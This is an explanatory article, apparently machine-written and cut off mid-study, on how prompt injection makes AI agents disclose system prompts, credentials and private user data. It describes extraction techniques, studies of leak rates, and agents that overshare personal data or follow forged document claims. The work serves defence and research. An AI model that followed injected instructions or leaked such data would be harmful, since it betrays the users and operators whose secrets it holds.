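# How prompt injection makes AI agents disclose their context, system prompts and stored conversations

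## What an agent's context contains and why injected text can reach it

Prompt injection attacks software that uses a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from someone entitled to give them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says the name comes from his 2022 blog post. He based it on SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs part of a visitor's input as a command.

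The damage an injection can do depends on what the model can read and which tools it can use. Many companies now run language models as agents, which call tools in a loop and act on the results. An agent may have a customer's medical claim, the company's internal rules and a database password in its context at once, and it may also be able to send email. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, distinguish two results of a successful injection. In goal hijacking, the model carries out a different task from the one its operator set. In prompt leakage, it reveals privileged text, and it can do so while answering a request that looks harmless.

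### How software assembles the context

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. The software around it has to supply, every time, whatever the model needs for its next output, and the whole of that text is the context window. (Engineers also use the phrase for the maximum length of the text.)

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, builds its prompt. The prompt opens with a system message from OpenAI, a list of the available tools and base instructions. The software then adds a description of which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the developer or user, and the current working folder. The user's request comes last. The developer's instructions, which come before the conversation, are the system prompt. OpenAI labels its own messages "system" and those of the company building the product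 "developer", but much of the literature uses "system prompt" for both.

The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, a structured request to run an outside operation with arguments the model supplies. For a tool call, the software runs the operation, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A file that the agent opened at its second step is therefore still in the context at its fortieth, whether or not the task still needs it. When the user sends another message, the software also sends the earlier messages and tool calls. Codex shortens this list of messages and tool calls only when it passes a set length, replacing it with a smaller list that represents the conversation so far. This is done to save space, and Bolin describes no step that checks for secrets and removes them.

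Some of the text may come from earlier sessions, a session being one continuous conversation or task run. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, write the context at a given step as

C = A(I, H, p, q)

where I stands for the system- and developer-level instructions, H for the history of the current session, p for the stored information that the software brings in at that step, q for the current input, and A for the procedure that puts them together. The stored information p is usually a small part of everything the system keeps. Software may load it by default at the start of every session, or only when a search, a file access or a tool call fetches it. Memory, meaning information kept from earlier sessions for use in later ones, can work either way. Many agents also save checkpoints and session transcripts, which are records of their state and their messages,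 and those can hold copies of all of the above.

### A health insurer's support agent

Take an invented case. A health insurer runs a support agent on its website, and the agent has tools for looking up claims, searching internal documents, fetching attachments and sending email. A member asks why the insurer refused to pay for a course of physiotherapy. A few steps into the task, the context window holds these items:

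| Item | How it got there | Who could have written it |
|--|--|--|
| Instructions on tone, permitted topics and the privacy of other members | System prompt | The insurer's developers |
| An API key for the claims database | System prompt; a developer pasted it in during testing and forgot it | The insurer's developers |
| The member's claim, with a diagnosis and bank details | The member typed part of it and uploaded a form | The member |
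| The internal procedure for disputed claims, including the sum below which staff pay without review | A search of the insurer's documents | The insurer's staff |
| The text of the clinic's invoice | The result of a tool call | The clinic, or anyone who can use its account on the insurer's portal |

An API key is a credential, a string that gives whoever holds it access to a system. The agent doesn't need to see this one, because the software that runs the database lookup could hold it instead. Serpa and colleagues cite guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for developers, that API keys and database credentials do not belong in a system prompt.

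Keys also reach the context in less obvious ways. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes long conversations in which an agent reads credentials for a legitimate reason, such as fixing a database connection. The credentials stay in its working context, and when a later task calls for connection details, the agent copies the live values into a new document, even with no attacker involved.

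### One stream of tokens

The table has a column for who wrote each item, but the model receives nothing quite like it. The software labels every message with a role, such as system, user or tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, explains that each message becomes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, represented as numbers) before it enters the model. The role labels are part of the same sequence. In Willison's phrase, everything, including the insurer's rules and the clinic's invoice, gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

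Other kinds of software had this problem long ago and now enforce a boundary between instructions and data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from several universities and companies, gives two examples. Processors can mark regions of memory as data and block the execution of anything stored there. Databases accept "prepared statements", which keep the command separate from the visitor's input so that the input can't become part of the command. Language models have no such mechanism, and adding one would be awkward because people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds while working. A programming agent, for example, would be of little use if it ignored the setup steps in a project's documentation.

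Since nothing outside the model enforces the roles, the model has to infer them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how it does this. The study wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers, or probes, to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only what the labels contributed. When the probes were then applied to real conversations in four open models, how the text sounded affected their results far more than its label did. For user messages relabelled as tool output, the probes still put the probability that the text came from a user at 76 to 88%, and never put the probability of "tool" above 20%.

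The same measure predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 injection attempts against an agent that had access to a secret file. The success rate rose from 2% when the injected request registered least strongly as user text to 70% when it registered most strongly. The four models are mid-sized, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. But the result explains why a correct label on the clinic's invoice protects the insurer less than its developers might assume.

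### The instruction hierarchy

Developers of language models have responded mainly with training. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message sources that tells the model which instruction wins when two conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's current order as system, developer, user, tool, and they state the rule precisely. Start with the set B₀ of all possible responses. Go down the ranking, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the i-th role's instructions would accept. Then

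Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the insurer's instructions forbid revealing the key. The model can then give any response that doesn't contain the key. The member asks for an answer in French, which is compatible with that rule and narrows the allowed responses to French ones without the key. If the invoice contains a request for the key, no allowed response can satisfy it, so the model should ignore it.

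Taken literally, this rule would still let a tool result add any demand that no higher message happens to forbid. The *Model Spec* is stricter. It gives tool outputs and quoted text "No Authority" by default, so the model should treat instructions inside them as information unless someone higher up has delegated authority to them. (OpenAI has revised the document since; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the changes made in August 2026 and mention none to this ranking.)

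Training makes a model more likely to behave this way but doesn't guarantee it. Guo and colleagues had one model invent conflicting instructions while a second, GPT-5-Mini, learned to resist them, and short programs scored each response. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attempt in eight still succeeded. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) creates training examples by pairing two incompatible text-processing instructions, then swapping which one comes from the system and which from the user, so that the right answer depends only on the role.

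OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's production models do not yet fully match the specification, partly because no training process can cover every situation and partly because a model may learn to give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. On average, the models upheld the system prompt against the user 84.6% of the time, but upheld the user's task against instructions in tool results only 69.6% of the time. Doing well on the first did not guarantee doing well on the second, as one version of Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% and 61.2%. Adding a detailed warning about prompt injection to the system prompt raised the average on tool results from 63.4% to 76.2%. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6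 resisted every tool-result injection in the set, while Qwen 3 235B resisted about one in twenty.

A model that passes every test in a fixed set may still fail against an attacker who can keep trying. Ye and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human testers and adaptive attacks came close to a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect benchmark results. They suspect that such models have learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to track where text comes from. Serpa and colleagues let an AI agent under human direction keep changing its approach, and it got a secret out of the system prompts of 296 of 363 models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the protection that the hierarchy offers "probabilistic at best" and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. The best recent scores count somewhat against that conjecture.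 Even so, models only tend to follow the hierarchy, and an insurer that relies on it cannot know in advance which input will be the exception.

### Direct and indirect injection

An injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email, a document or a tool result. Serpa and colleagues stress that the difference depends on how the text reaches the agent, not on how openly it states its purpose.

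The channel matters because it usually changes who the victim is. A member who attempts a direct injection against the insurer's agent already knows what is in the claim. That member could gain the internal procedure and the API key, so the insurer is the victim. With an indirect injection in the invoice, the member may be using the agent in good faith while somebody else tries to obtain the diagnosis and the bank details.

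### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an agent is open to theft of this kind. The danger arises when one agent combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally, in a way that could carry the data out

The insurer's agent has all three: it reads claims and internal documents, it reads invoices from outside the company, and it can send email. Each tool looks reasonable alone, so it is easy to create the combination by accident. Willison is particularly worried about people who connect tools from different suppliers, because no single supplier can then see the whole combination. He counts more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated data theft by mid-2025, and says vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually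 by blocking the route by which data could leave.

The test was designed for indirect injection, so it can miss leaks from direct injection. In a direct injection, the attacker reads the agent's replies, so an agent with no email tool or web access can still reveal its system prompt. The test also doesn't distinguish between kinds of private data, although the insurer's agent has to send some of it somewhere to work.

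### Reading, disclosure and exfiltration

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last difficulty by separating access from authorization. The insurer's agent may need the member's diagnosis to look up the rules on physiotherapy, but that does not authorize it to include the diagnosis in a request to a company that runs customer surveys. Ordinary tool permissions do not enforce this distinction, because they control whether the agent may use the survey tool but not what it may write in each field.

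Dong and colleagues define a violation as occurring when an item is present in the context, the model generates an argument that contains the item or something derived from it, and the policy does not allow that item, from that source, to go into that field for that purpose and destination. They treat executing the call as a separate event, since the software can still block a call after the model has written it.

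Theft by prompt injection can be separated into three events. First, the model becomes able to read an item. For the API key, this happened when the developer pasted it in, with no attacker involved. The second event is disclosure, when the model puts the item into a reply or a tool-call argument. The third is exfiltration, when the disclosed item reaches the attacker.

The gap between the last two events depends on the route of the attack. In a direct injection they happen almost together, because the member has the key as soon as it appears in the reply, unless a filter removes it first. In an indirect injection the reply goes to an innocent member, and the attacker who planted text in the invoice gains nothing until the agent sends an email or makes some other outside request that the attacker can receive. The agent might instead copy the diagnosis into a case note in the insurer's own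 records. The software would have carried out the copy, and this would be a disclosure if the policy forbids it, but the data would still be inside the company.

Published figures often cover only one of these events. Dong and colleagues, for instance, used made-up profiles and captured each proposed tool call on their own machine before it could run. Their results therefore measure how often models disclose data, but not how often stolen data reaches an attacker.

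## How often system prompts leak and what they reveal

When a system prompt leaks through direct injection, the attacker reads it in the reply, so these leaks are easier to count than thefts by indirect injection. Some researchers write a system prompt containing a secret and check whether the secret appears in the replies, so they know exactly what leaked. Others attack products that people already use. Their results are more realistic, but they have to work out whether the text they got back is the real prompt.

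### A planted secret in 363 models

In November 2026 Serpa and colleagues published NEVAN, a test with a planted secret. The earlier studies they list covered two to ten models each. NEVAN covered every text model in the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through a single account. On October 6 that catalogue had 363 text-model entries, not counting duplicates.

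Every model received the same short system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it in any form. A human-directed agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attacked the models and could only send messages as an ordinary user. The test software removed the code from each reply before passing the reply to the agent, so the agent learned whether the exact string had appeared but never saw it.

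The 296 models already mentioned disclosed the code at least once. Another 50 answered but never disclosed it. The researchers could not test the remaining 17, some of which return only audio or were no longer available. Excluding those 17 raises the share that leaked the code from 82% to 86%.

Most of the leaks took little effort. Techniques the researchers had prepared in advance produced 234 of them, and a single message was enough in about nine cases out of ten. The agent then ran alone for five and a half hours and got the code out of 59 more models. The researcher then steered it through the remaining models, where it succeeded only once in some 2,700 further conversations.

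The 50 models that did not disclose the code include many of the newest flagships, such as Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and the GPT-6 models in the catalogue. Slightly older flagships, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5, disclosed it. Each catalogue entry counts once, however many people use it, and the entries include four versions of GPT-4o and a number of small role-play models. The 82% figure is therefore not a measure of the risk to a company that runs its product on a current flagship.

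Newer models are not always safer, though. GPT-5 did not disclose the code, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did. Claude Opus 4.6 also disclosed the code, even though it had resisted every tool-result injection in the benchmark by McCauley and colleagues.

Serpa and colleagues treat a success as evidence only that a model put a user's request above its system instruction at least once. They did not repeat each technique on each model, so their results cannot be used to calculate a leak rate per attempt or rank the techniques. More than half of the successful attempts involved a language other than English, most often French, but the agent tried French first and stopped testing each model once it disclosed the code.

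The code also had no meaning, and the system prompt did not label it as a password or a patient's record, which a model might be less likely to disclose. Serpa and colleagues leave that question to later work. They counted only the exact string as a leak, so a model that disclosed half of the code, or an encoded version, would be among the 50 scored as not leaking it.

A test that a model fails after a single successful attack is a poor measure of how the model usually behaves. It is still a sensible test for credentials, because an attacker needs to extract a credential only once.

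### 1,200 applications on six platforms

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (June 2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 200 applications already in use on each of six platforms where developers publish chatbots and agents: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze and the platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They sent each application a set of extraction requests collected from public sources, repeating each request ten times.

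Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked, with rates ranging from 81.0% on one platform to 93.5% on another. The results do not match these rates to named platforms. Serpa and colleagues cite a similar figure from 2025, when Ogundoyin and colleagues found 92.2% of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT vulnerable to prompt extraction.

Because these prompts are private, Yang and colleagues asked developers who had left contact details whether the leaked text was genuine. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same request produced text with the same meaning in at least seven of ten tries and two researchers then independently judged it to be the prompt. They contacted 368 developers, so the repetition test probably decided most of the 1,064 cases. Passing this test is better evidence of a reliable leak than a single success, but an application could also pass by inventing the same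 plausible prompt every time.

The leaked prompts varied a good deal in what they exposed:

| Content | Share of leaking applications |
|--|--|
| Task instructions and operating rules | 100% |
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% |
| Material from the application's private documents | 4.7% |
| The developer's name, email address, phone number or home address | 2.9% |
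| Access secrets, such as API keys and private API addresses | 1.6% |
| Rules against injection and misuse for the underlying model | 0.8% |

The 1.6% is about 17 applications. Not all of them exposed a working key, since the category also covers private addresses and system identifiers, but a popular travel planner did. Its developer had put a key for Amap, a Chinese mapping service, into the system prompt so the application could plan routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have run up usage on the developer's account. The developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers.

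All six platforms acknowledged the reports, but only Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem, both as a medium-severity vulnerability. Yang and colleagues quote OpenAI's public policy, which says that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate faults that engineers can fix one by one. Many of the developers who replied were surprised that users could obtain their prompts.

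### Why an instruction to keep the prompt secret often fails

About 52% of the applications that leaked their system prompts had an instruction in the prompt not to reveal it. Such instructions often fail, but their success rate is unknown. The researchers could read only the leaked prompts, so they could not tell how many of the 136 applications that did not leak had a similar instruction.

In a controlled test, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models known system prompts and measured how closely the text an attacker recovered matched the originals in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. Their paper, *Just Ask*, reports an average score of 0.719 with no protection, 0.676 with a one-line request for secrecy, and 0.587 with a long instruction that listed the known extraction techniques. For Claude Opus 4.5, the score rose very slightly with the one-line request.

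Yang and colleagues looked inside three open models for the reason. Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. They measured how the model's output divides its attention between the instruction to keep the prompt secret and the attacker's request:

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

Here A_def is the average attention on the tokens of the secrecy instruction, and A_adv is the average on the tokens of the request. A low ratio means that attention to the request dominates. For each model, Yang and colleagues combined 10 system prompts, 200 extraction requests and 100 secrecy instructions into 200,000 cases, and used GPT-4.1 to separate the clear successes from the clear refusals. The ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, and the difference was already visible at the first token of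 the reply. They call this "attention drift".

They then traced where the gap arises. The model first gives every earlier token a score for how well it matches what the model is looking for. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention by raising them exponentially, so that a small lead in the scores becomes a larger lead in attention. Most tokens have negative scores and end up with almost nothing. For the rest, the study derives the approximation

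P_A / P_D ≈ exp(μ_A − μ_D) × (|A| ρ_A) / (|D| ρ_D)

where A stands for the attacker's request and D for the secrecy instruction. P is the share of attention, μ the mean of the scores that are not negative, ρ the fraction of tokens that have such scores, and |A| and |D| the numbers of tokens.

This effect looks modest in the study's averages. For Llama 3.1, μ is 0.727 for the request and 0.631 for the instruction, and ρ is about 8% higher for the request. If both texts are equally long, the formula gives the request about 1.2 times as much attention as the instruction for Llama 3.1 and about 1.6 times as much for Mistral. Gaps can be larger in single cases, but these averages do not suggest that softmax alone lets the request crowd out the instruction.

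Drift may cause the leak or only accompany it, since a model that is about to comply with a request would presumably attend to that request anyway. Yang and colleagues have some evidence that drift is a cause from tests of AREA, a defence they built to pull attention back to the secrecy instruction. AREA protected one model less well when they left the attention part out of its training. Leaving out the part that rehearses refusals reduced protection slightly more, so attention is at most one factor. Serpa and colleagues also cite preliminary work from 2026 by Neelappa and Muke, who found a causal link between attention to injected instructions and compliance with them.

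All three models in the main analysis have seven or eight billion parameters, and one, Llama 2, dates from 2023. Attention drift is a plausible explanation of how such models fail, but nobody has tested whether it explains the leaks on the commercial platforms.

### How researchers check that an extracted prompt is real

A model asked for its instructions may make some up. This is a serious problem when nobody outside the company has seen the prompt, because outsiders can't check the answer against the original. It hardly matters when the prompt contains a planted code, since a model won't guess 16 random characters.

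Zheng and colleagues judged whether an extraction had succeeded by how consistent a model's answers were, reasoning that a model that invents its answers should give different ones each time. In January 2026 their AI agent questioned 41 models through OpenRouter, choosing among 28 techniques based on what had worked so far. They converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then scored how close the embeddings were for two answers to the same technique and for answers to different techniques, and counted the extraction as a success if the two scores averaged at least 0.7.

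By this standard they succeeded with all 41 models. The result depends heavily on where they drew the line:

| Minimum consistency score | Models that pass |
|--|--|
| 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 90.2% |
| 0.80 | 73.2% |
| 0.85 | 46.3% |

For a few products, the researchers could compare the extracted text with the real system prompt, and the results show that the method can recover genuine content. xAI has published the system prompt of its Grok models, and the text extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to it. For a subagent of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the similarity was 0.94 to a copy that others had recovered by reverse-engineering the software. The similarity was 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 for OpenAI's Codex, two programming agents with public source code.

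It is unclear whether most of the 41 models revealed their actual system prompts. Only Grok produced its prompt word for word. Another 12 gave detailed rules, and the other 28 gave little beyond a name and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless. Eleven named the wrong company as their developer.

A simpler explanation for answers like these is that companies train their models to describe themselves in such terms. A model that a researcher reaches directly through an API may have no hidden system prompt and could still give the same account of its "instructions" every time. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement between answers, not accuracy.

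In their controlled tests, consistency tracked the true similarity closely, with a correlation of 0.94, but these tests do not fully settle the matter. The prompts they used to compare defences included identities and guidelines from their own earlier extractions, so a model that gave its usual description of itself would match part of such a prompt without copying from it.

### Why longer prompts are harder to recover in full

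A prompt of two sentences is easy to paraphrase without losing anything. The system prompt of a working agent may run to thousands of tokens and contain tool descriptions, output formats and rules with several branches. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested how much difference this makes. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity:

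| Level | Approximate length in tokens | Contents |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | 100 | A role to play |
| 2 | 250 | A role, plus either output formats or tools |
| 3 | 500 | A role, formats, tools and multi-step logic |
| 4 | 600 | The same, plus defences against extraction |
| 5 | 4,000 or more | Real prompts from commercial services |

A simple extraction attack recovered less at each increase in prompt length, on all five of the study's similarity measures. Length is only part of the reason, because the longer prompts also had more structure and defences, and the study did not vary these separately.

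Another obstacle is that users of an agent often see only a fraction of what the model writes. Li and colleagues express this as

y = f(LLM(x | θ))

where θ is the system prompt, x is what the user sends, y is what the user sees, and f is whatever the software does to the model's output in between. In a plain chatbot f does nothing. In an agent it may hide the model's reasoning and its tool calls and show only the final answer, or turn the output into a click on a screen. When Li and colleagues hid everything except the final answer, the attack recovered less.

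Li and colleagues also show that BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100, can easily mislead. They scored two candidate extractions of a sample prompt that tells an agent to look in the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. One repeated the wording but said that the agent must refuse to do each of these things. The other described the task correctly in different words and layout. The version with the opposite meaning scored 59.1 and the correct one 2.5.

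They therefore added a measure that lists the important terms in the real prompt, such as tool names and restrictions, and counts how many appear in the extracted one. Their own attack, which rebuilds a prompt part by part, recovered 31% of these terms on average from the chatbot, although the extracted prompts scored 75% for similarity in meaning. The two studies used different embeddings, so these figures do not apply exactly to *Just Ask*, but they are a reason to doubt that a similarity of 0.7 means a nearly complete prompt.

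Attacks on six agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers recovered from 4% to 77% of the important terms in their system prompts. The highest figure was for a phone agent and the lowest was for SeeAct, a web agent with very long tool descriptions. In a separate test on chatbots, adding an instruction not to disclose the prompt lowered the share of important terms recovered from 50% to 15%. The recovered text's similarity in meaning to the original fell only from 81% to 73%, so the attacker lost most of the specifics but kept the gist. None of the attacks in that test was designed to get around a defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

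None of this protects a short secret inside a long prompt, because someone who wants the insurer's API key doesn't need to reconstruct the rest.

### How much a leaked prompt matters

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It locates the real danger in storing a password where the model can read it, or relying on the prompt to decide which user may do what, rather than in the disclosure itself. Keeping the exact wording private would achieve little, because people who use a product for a while can work out many of its rules from how it responds.

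AI companies' experience gives this view some support. xAI publishes Grok's prompt and still runs a business on the model. Other companies' prompts circulate anyway, and Serpa and colleagues point to public collections of system prompts from Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products.

There is no real dispute that leaked credentials do immediate harm. Only 1.6% of the leaking applications were found to expose them, but anyone could open and question those applications.

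Opinions differ more about tool details and internal rules. Yang and colleagues argue that both help with later attacks, and cite public vulnerability reports on a programming agent and an email assistant in which the prompt leaked along with other data. Li and colleagues tried to measure the benefit by running an injection against their chatbot with and without an extracted system prompt attached. The injection succeeded 13% of the time without one and 77% of the time with the prompt that their own method had extracted.

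However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the leaked information, because the injections with and without the extracted prompt also differed in wording. An older extraction method that recovered almost none of the important terms still tripled the success rate, to 41%, so much of the gain must come from something other than knowledge of the prompt.

A competitor could also copy a leaked prompt, since every one in the study by Yang and colleagues contained the instructions that make the application work. Those instructions may be most of the value of a small product that consists of little more than a prompt. A large service such as Grok loses less because it also depends on its model and its users. Neither study measured actual business losses, and Yang and colleagues say their similarity scores do not capture how useful a stolen prompt would be.

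Some internal rules are themselves sensitive. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot has the daily transaction limit in its system prompt. It recommends enforcing the limit in ordinary software, where a user's prompts can't change it. This works because a customer who knows the limit still can't exceed it. It works less well for a rule like the health insurer's threshold below which staff pay disputed claims without review. Even if software applies that rule perfectly, a dishonest claimant who learns the threshold can still submit claims just under it. The insurer would have to keep the threshold out of the model's context and use other software to select which claims go to a reviewer.

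## How conversations, documents and credentials enter an agent's output

The insurer's rules and its forgotten API key are in the system prompt before a member starts a conversation. The diagnosis, the bank details and the internal procedure enter the context while the agent works. NEVAN and similar tests check for disclosure of a code planted in the system prompt, so their results don't show how readily an agent discloses material added later.

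### How private data gets into the context

Users type in much of the personal information themselves. In February 2026, paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan gave researchers their complete ChatGPT histories. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, and the median user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. Using the same pool of volunteers, Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found personal health data in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations, under a broad definition that covers diet and exercise habits as well as diagnoses. In both studies a language model classified the data, and people willing to hand over their whole history may not be typical, so the figures are only a rough guide.

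Some users also paste in credentials, for example so an agent can connect to a service for them. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that a single pasted key can end up in the conversation history, logs, memory, error messages and code that the agent writes, even before the agent has used the key. They work for Corvic AI, which makes a product that keeps keys away from models, but their account fits how agent software assembles the context.

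Programming agents can pick up credentials without anyone pasting them into the conversation. Developers often keep keys in a settings file called .env, next to the code. If the agent opens that file, the keys come back as a tool result. A developer can give the agent a written instruction not to read secrets, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls such an instruction "a preference, not enforcement".

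Tools can return credentials that nobody asked for. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills from one marketplace and ran the suspicious ones in an isolated environment with fake credentials. They found credential problems in 520 skills, about 3% of the sample. They judged 83 of these skills to be malicious and attributed the problems in the other 437 to carelessness.

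In the careless skills, 73.5% of the problems came from debugging output. A programmer may add a line that prints a token to check that the login works, then forget to delete the line. This does little harm on the programmer's own computer, but agent software puts whatever a script prints into the context window. One skill for Google's office software exposed the user's access tokens this way. After the researchers reported their findings, the marketplace removed all the malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which a credential was written directly into a skill's files.

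The sample counts every skill once, including old ones that few people may use, so the 3% figure doesn't measure a user's chance of being affected. The tests show how an injection can make carelessness worse. Chen and colleagues ran each suspicious skill three times normally and three times with an injection in the content it processed. Of the careless skills, 237 exposed a credential in at least one run with an injection but in no more than one normal run.

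Credentials are also common in the files that configure agents' connections to tools. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool provider runs a "server" that agents can call. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 88% of which require credentials. It also cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of them valid. The software can attach a key from a configuration file to requests without showing it to the model, but the key enters the context if the agent opens the file, which a programming agent might well do while debugging.

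### Permission to read and permission to send

The insurer's agent may read the diagnosis but not send it to just anyone. Privacy researchers explain this distinction with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's term "contextual integrity", which means that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. A patient expects a doctor to pass a diagnosis to a specialist, but not to an employer.

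In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong and colleagues write their definition of a violation as a condition that software can check:

Violation(d, s, p, r, f) = present(d, context) ∧ generated(d, f) ∧ ¬allow(s, d, p, r, f)

Here d is a piece of data, s is its source, p is the purpose of the operation, r is the destination of the tool call, and f is the field the model fills in. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The condition holds when d is in the context and the model writes it into f in violation of the policy.

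Suppose the insurer's agent has answered the member's question and now calls a customer survey company's tool. In the tool's "notes" field, the agent writes that the member was unhappy about a refused claim for physiotherapy after a spinal injury. The diagnosis (d), which came from the claim (s), was in the agent's context, and the agent wrote it into the "notes" field (f). The destination (r) is the survey company, and the purpose (p) is to measure satisfaction. If the insurer's policy does not allow this, the condition holds.

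The same data can be acceptable in one call and a violation in another:

| Data | Purpose | Destination and field | Allowed? |
|--|--|--|--|
| Diagnosis | Find the rules on physiotherapy | Internal document search, "query" | Yes |
| Diagnosis | Measure satisfaction | Survey company, "notes" | No |
| Bank details | Pay an approved claim | Payment system, "account" | Yes |
| Bank details | Ask for a missing invoice | Email to the clinic, "body" | No |

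Ordinary tool permissions would allow all four calls. Checking that a call has the right format helps little, because many tools have fields that accept any text. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) cites a count of 2,344 tool specifications for customised versions of ChatGPT, of which 36.9% had at least one loosely defined text field, such as "query", "notes" or "context".

The hard part of the condition is deciding what to "allow". Dong and colleagues use a trusted policy for this and ignore any reason the model gives for sending the data. Someone has to write that policy, and a real insurer's would need to cover far more combinations than the four in the table.

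### Disclosure without an attacker

Agents often send more data than a task needs, even when nobody is attacking them. Fu and Fu gave four models 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. When booking a hotel, an agent might add the passport number and home address from the user's profile to a request that doesn't need them. The models completed about 97% of the tasks, but the rate of unauthorized disclosure was 84% on everyday tasks and 76% on those with stricter privacy requirements. A written privacy instruction cut the rate to about 4%, but task success fell to about 72% because the models also left out information that the tools needed. *ToolMinimize* (2026) reports unnecessary sensitive data in 81 to 88% of real tool calls by language models.

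Newer models also put confidential information in their output. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework on 936 office tasks. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent includes a confidential background check in it. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked least often, in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework leaked most often, in 94.4%. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% of tasks in one framework and 45.0% in another.

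These rates are weak evidence of how often agents leak data in everyday use, because the researchers worded the tasks to tempt agents into sharing too much and kept only those on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. They also did not show the tested agents the privacy rules used for scoring. The differences between types of data are more informative. On average, the agents leaked credit card information in 17.1% of the cases where they could have, US social security numbers in 29.4%, booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. The agents seem to recognise data that looks secret much better than data that is private only because of its context. The insurer's agent may therefore protect the member's bank details better than the remark that she was too depressed to attend her appointments.

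### What happens when other text demands the data

If agents overshare unprompted, an attacker may only need to give them a plausible reason to do so. Dong and colleagues tested this with an attack that leaves the user's task unchanged. The agent reads a task-related document, such as a checklist or audit note, that falsely claims certain personal details are required.

The researchers gave each model a made-up customer profile with four protected fields (age, gender, income bracket and occupation) and asked it to draft background information for a product offer, which needed none of them. They varied the pressure in six steps, from empty profile fields with no accompanying document to a document that claimed the authority to override other instructions. They combined each step with four versions of the privacy policy, which gave 24 sessions per model. They tested five model configurations,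 two from DeepSeek and three from Anthropic's Claude family, and ran all 120 sessions through OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

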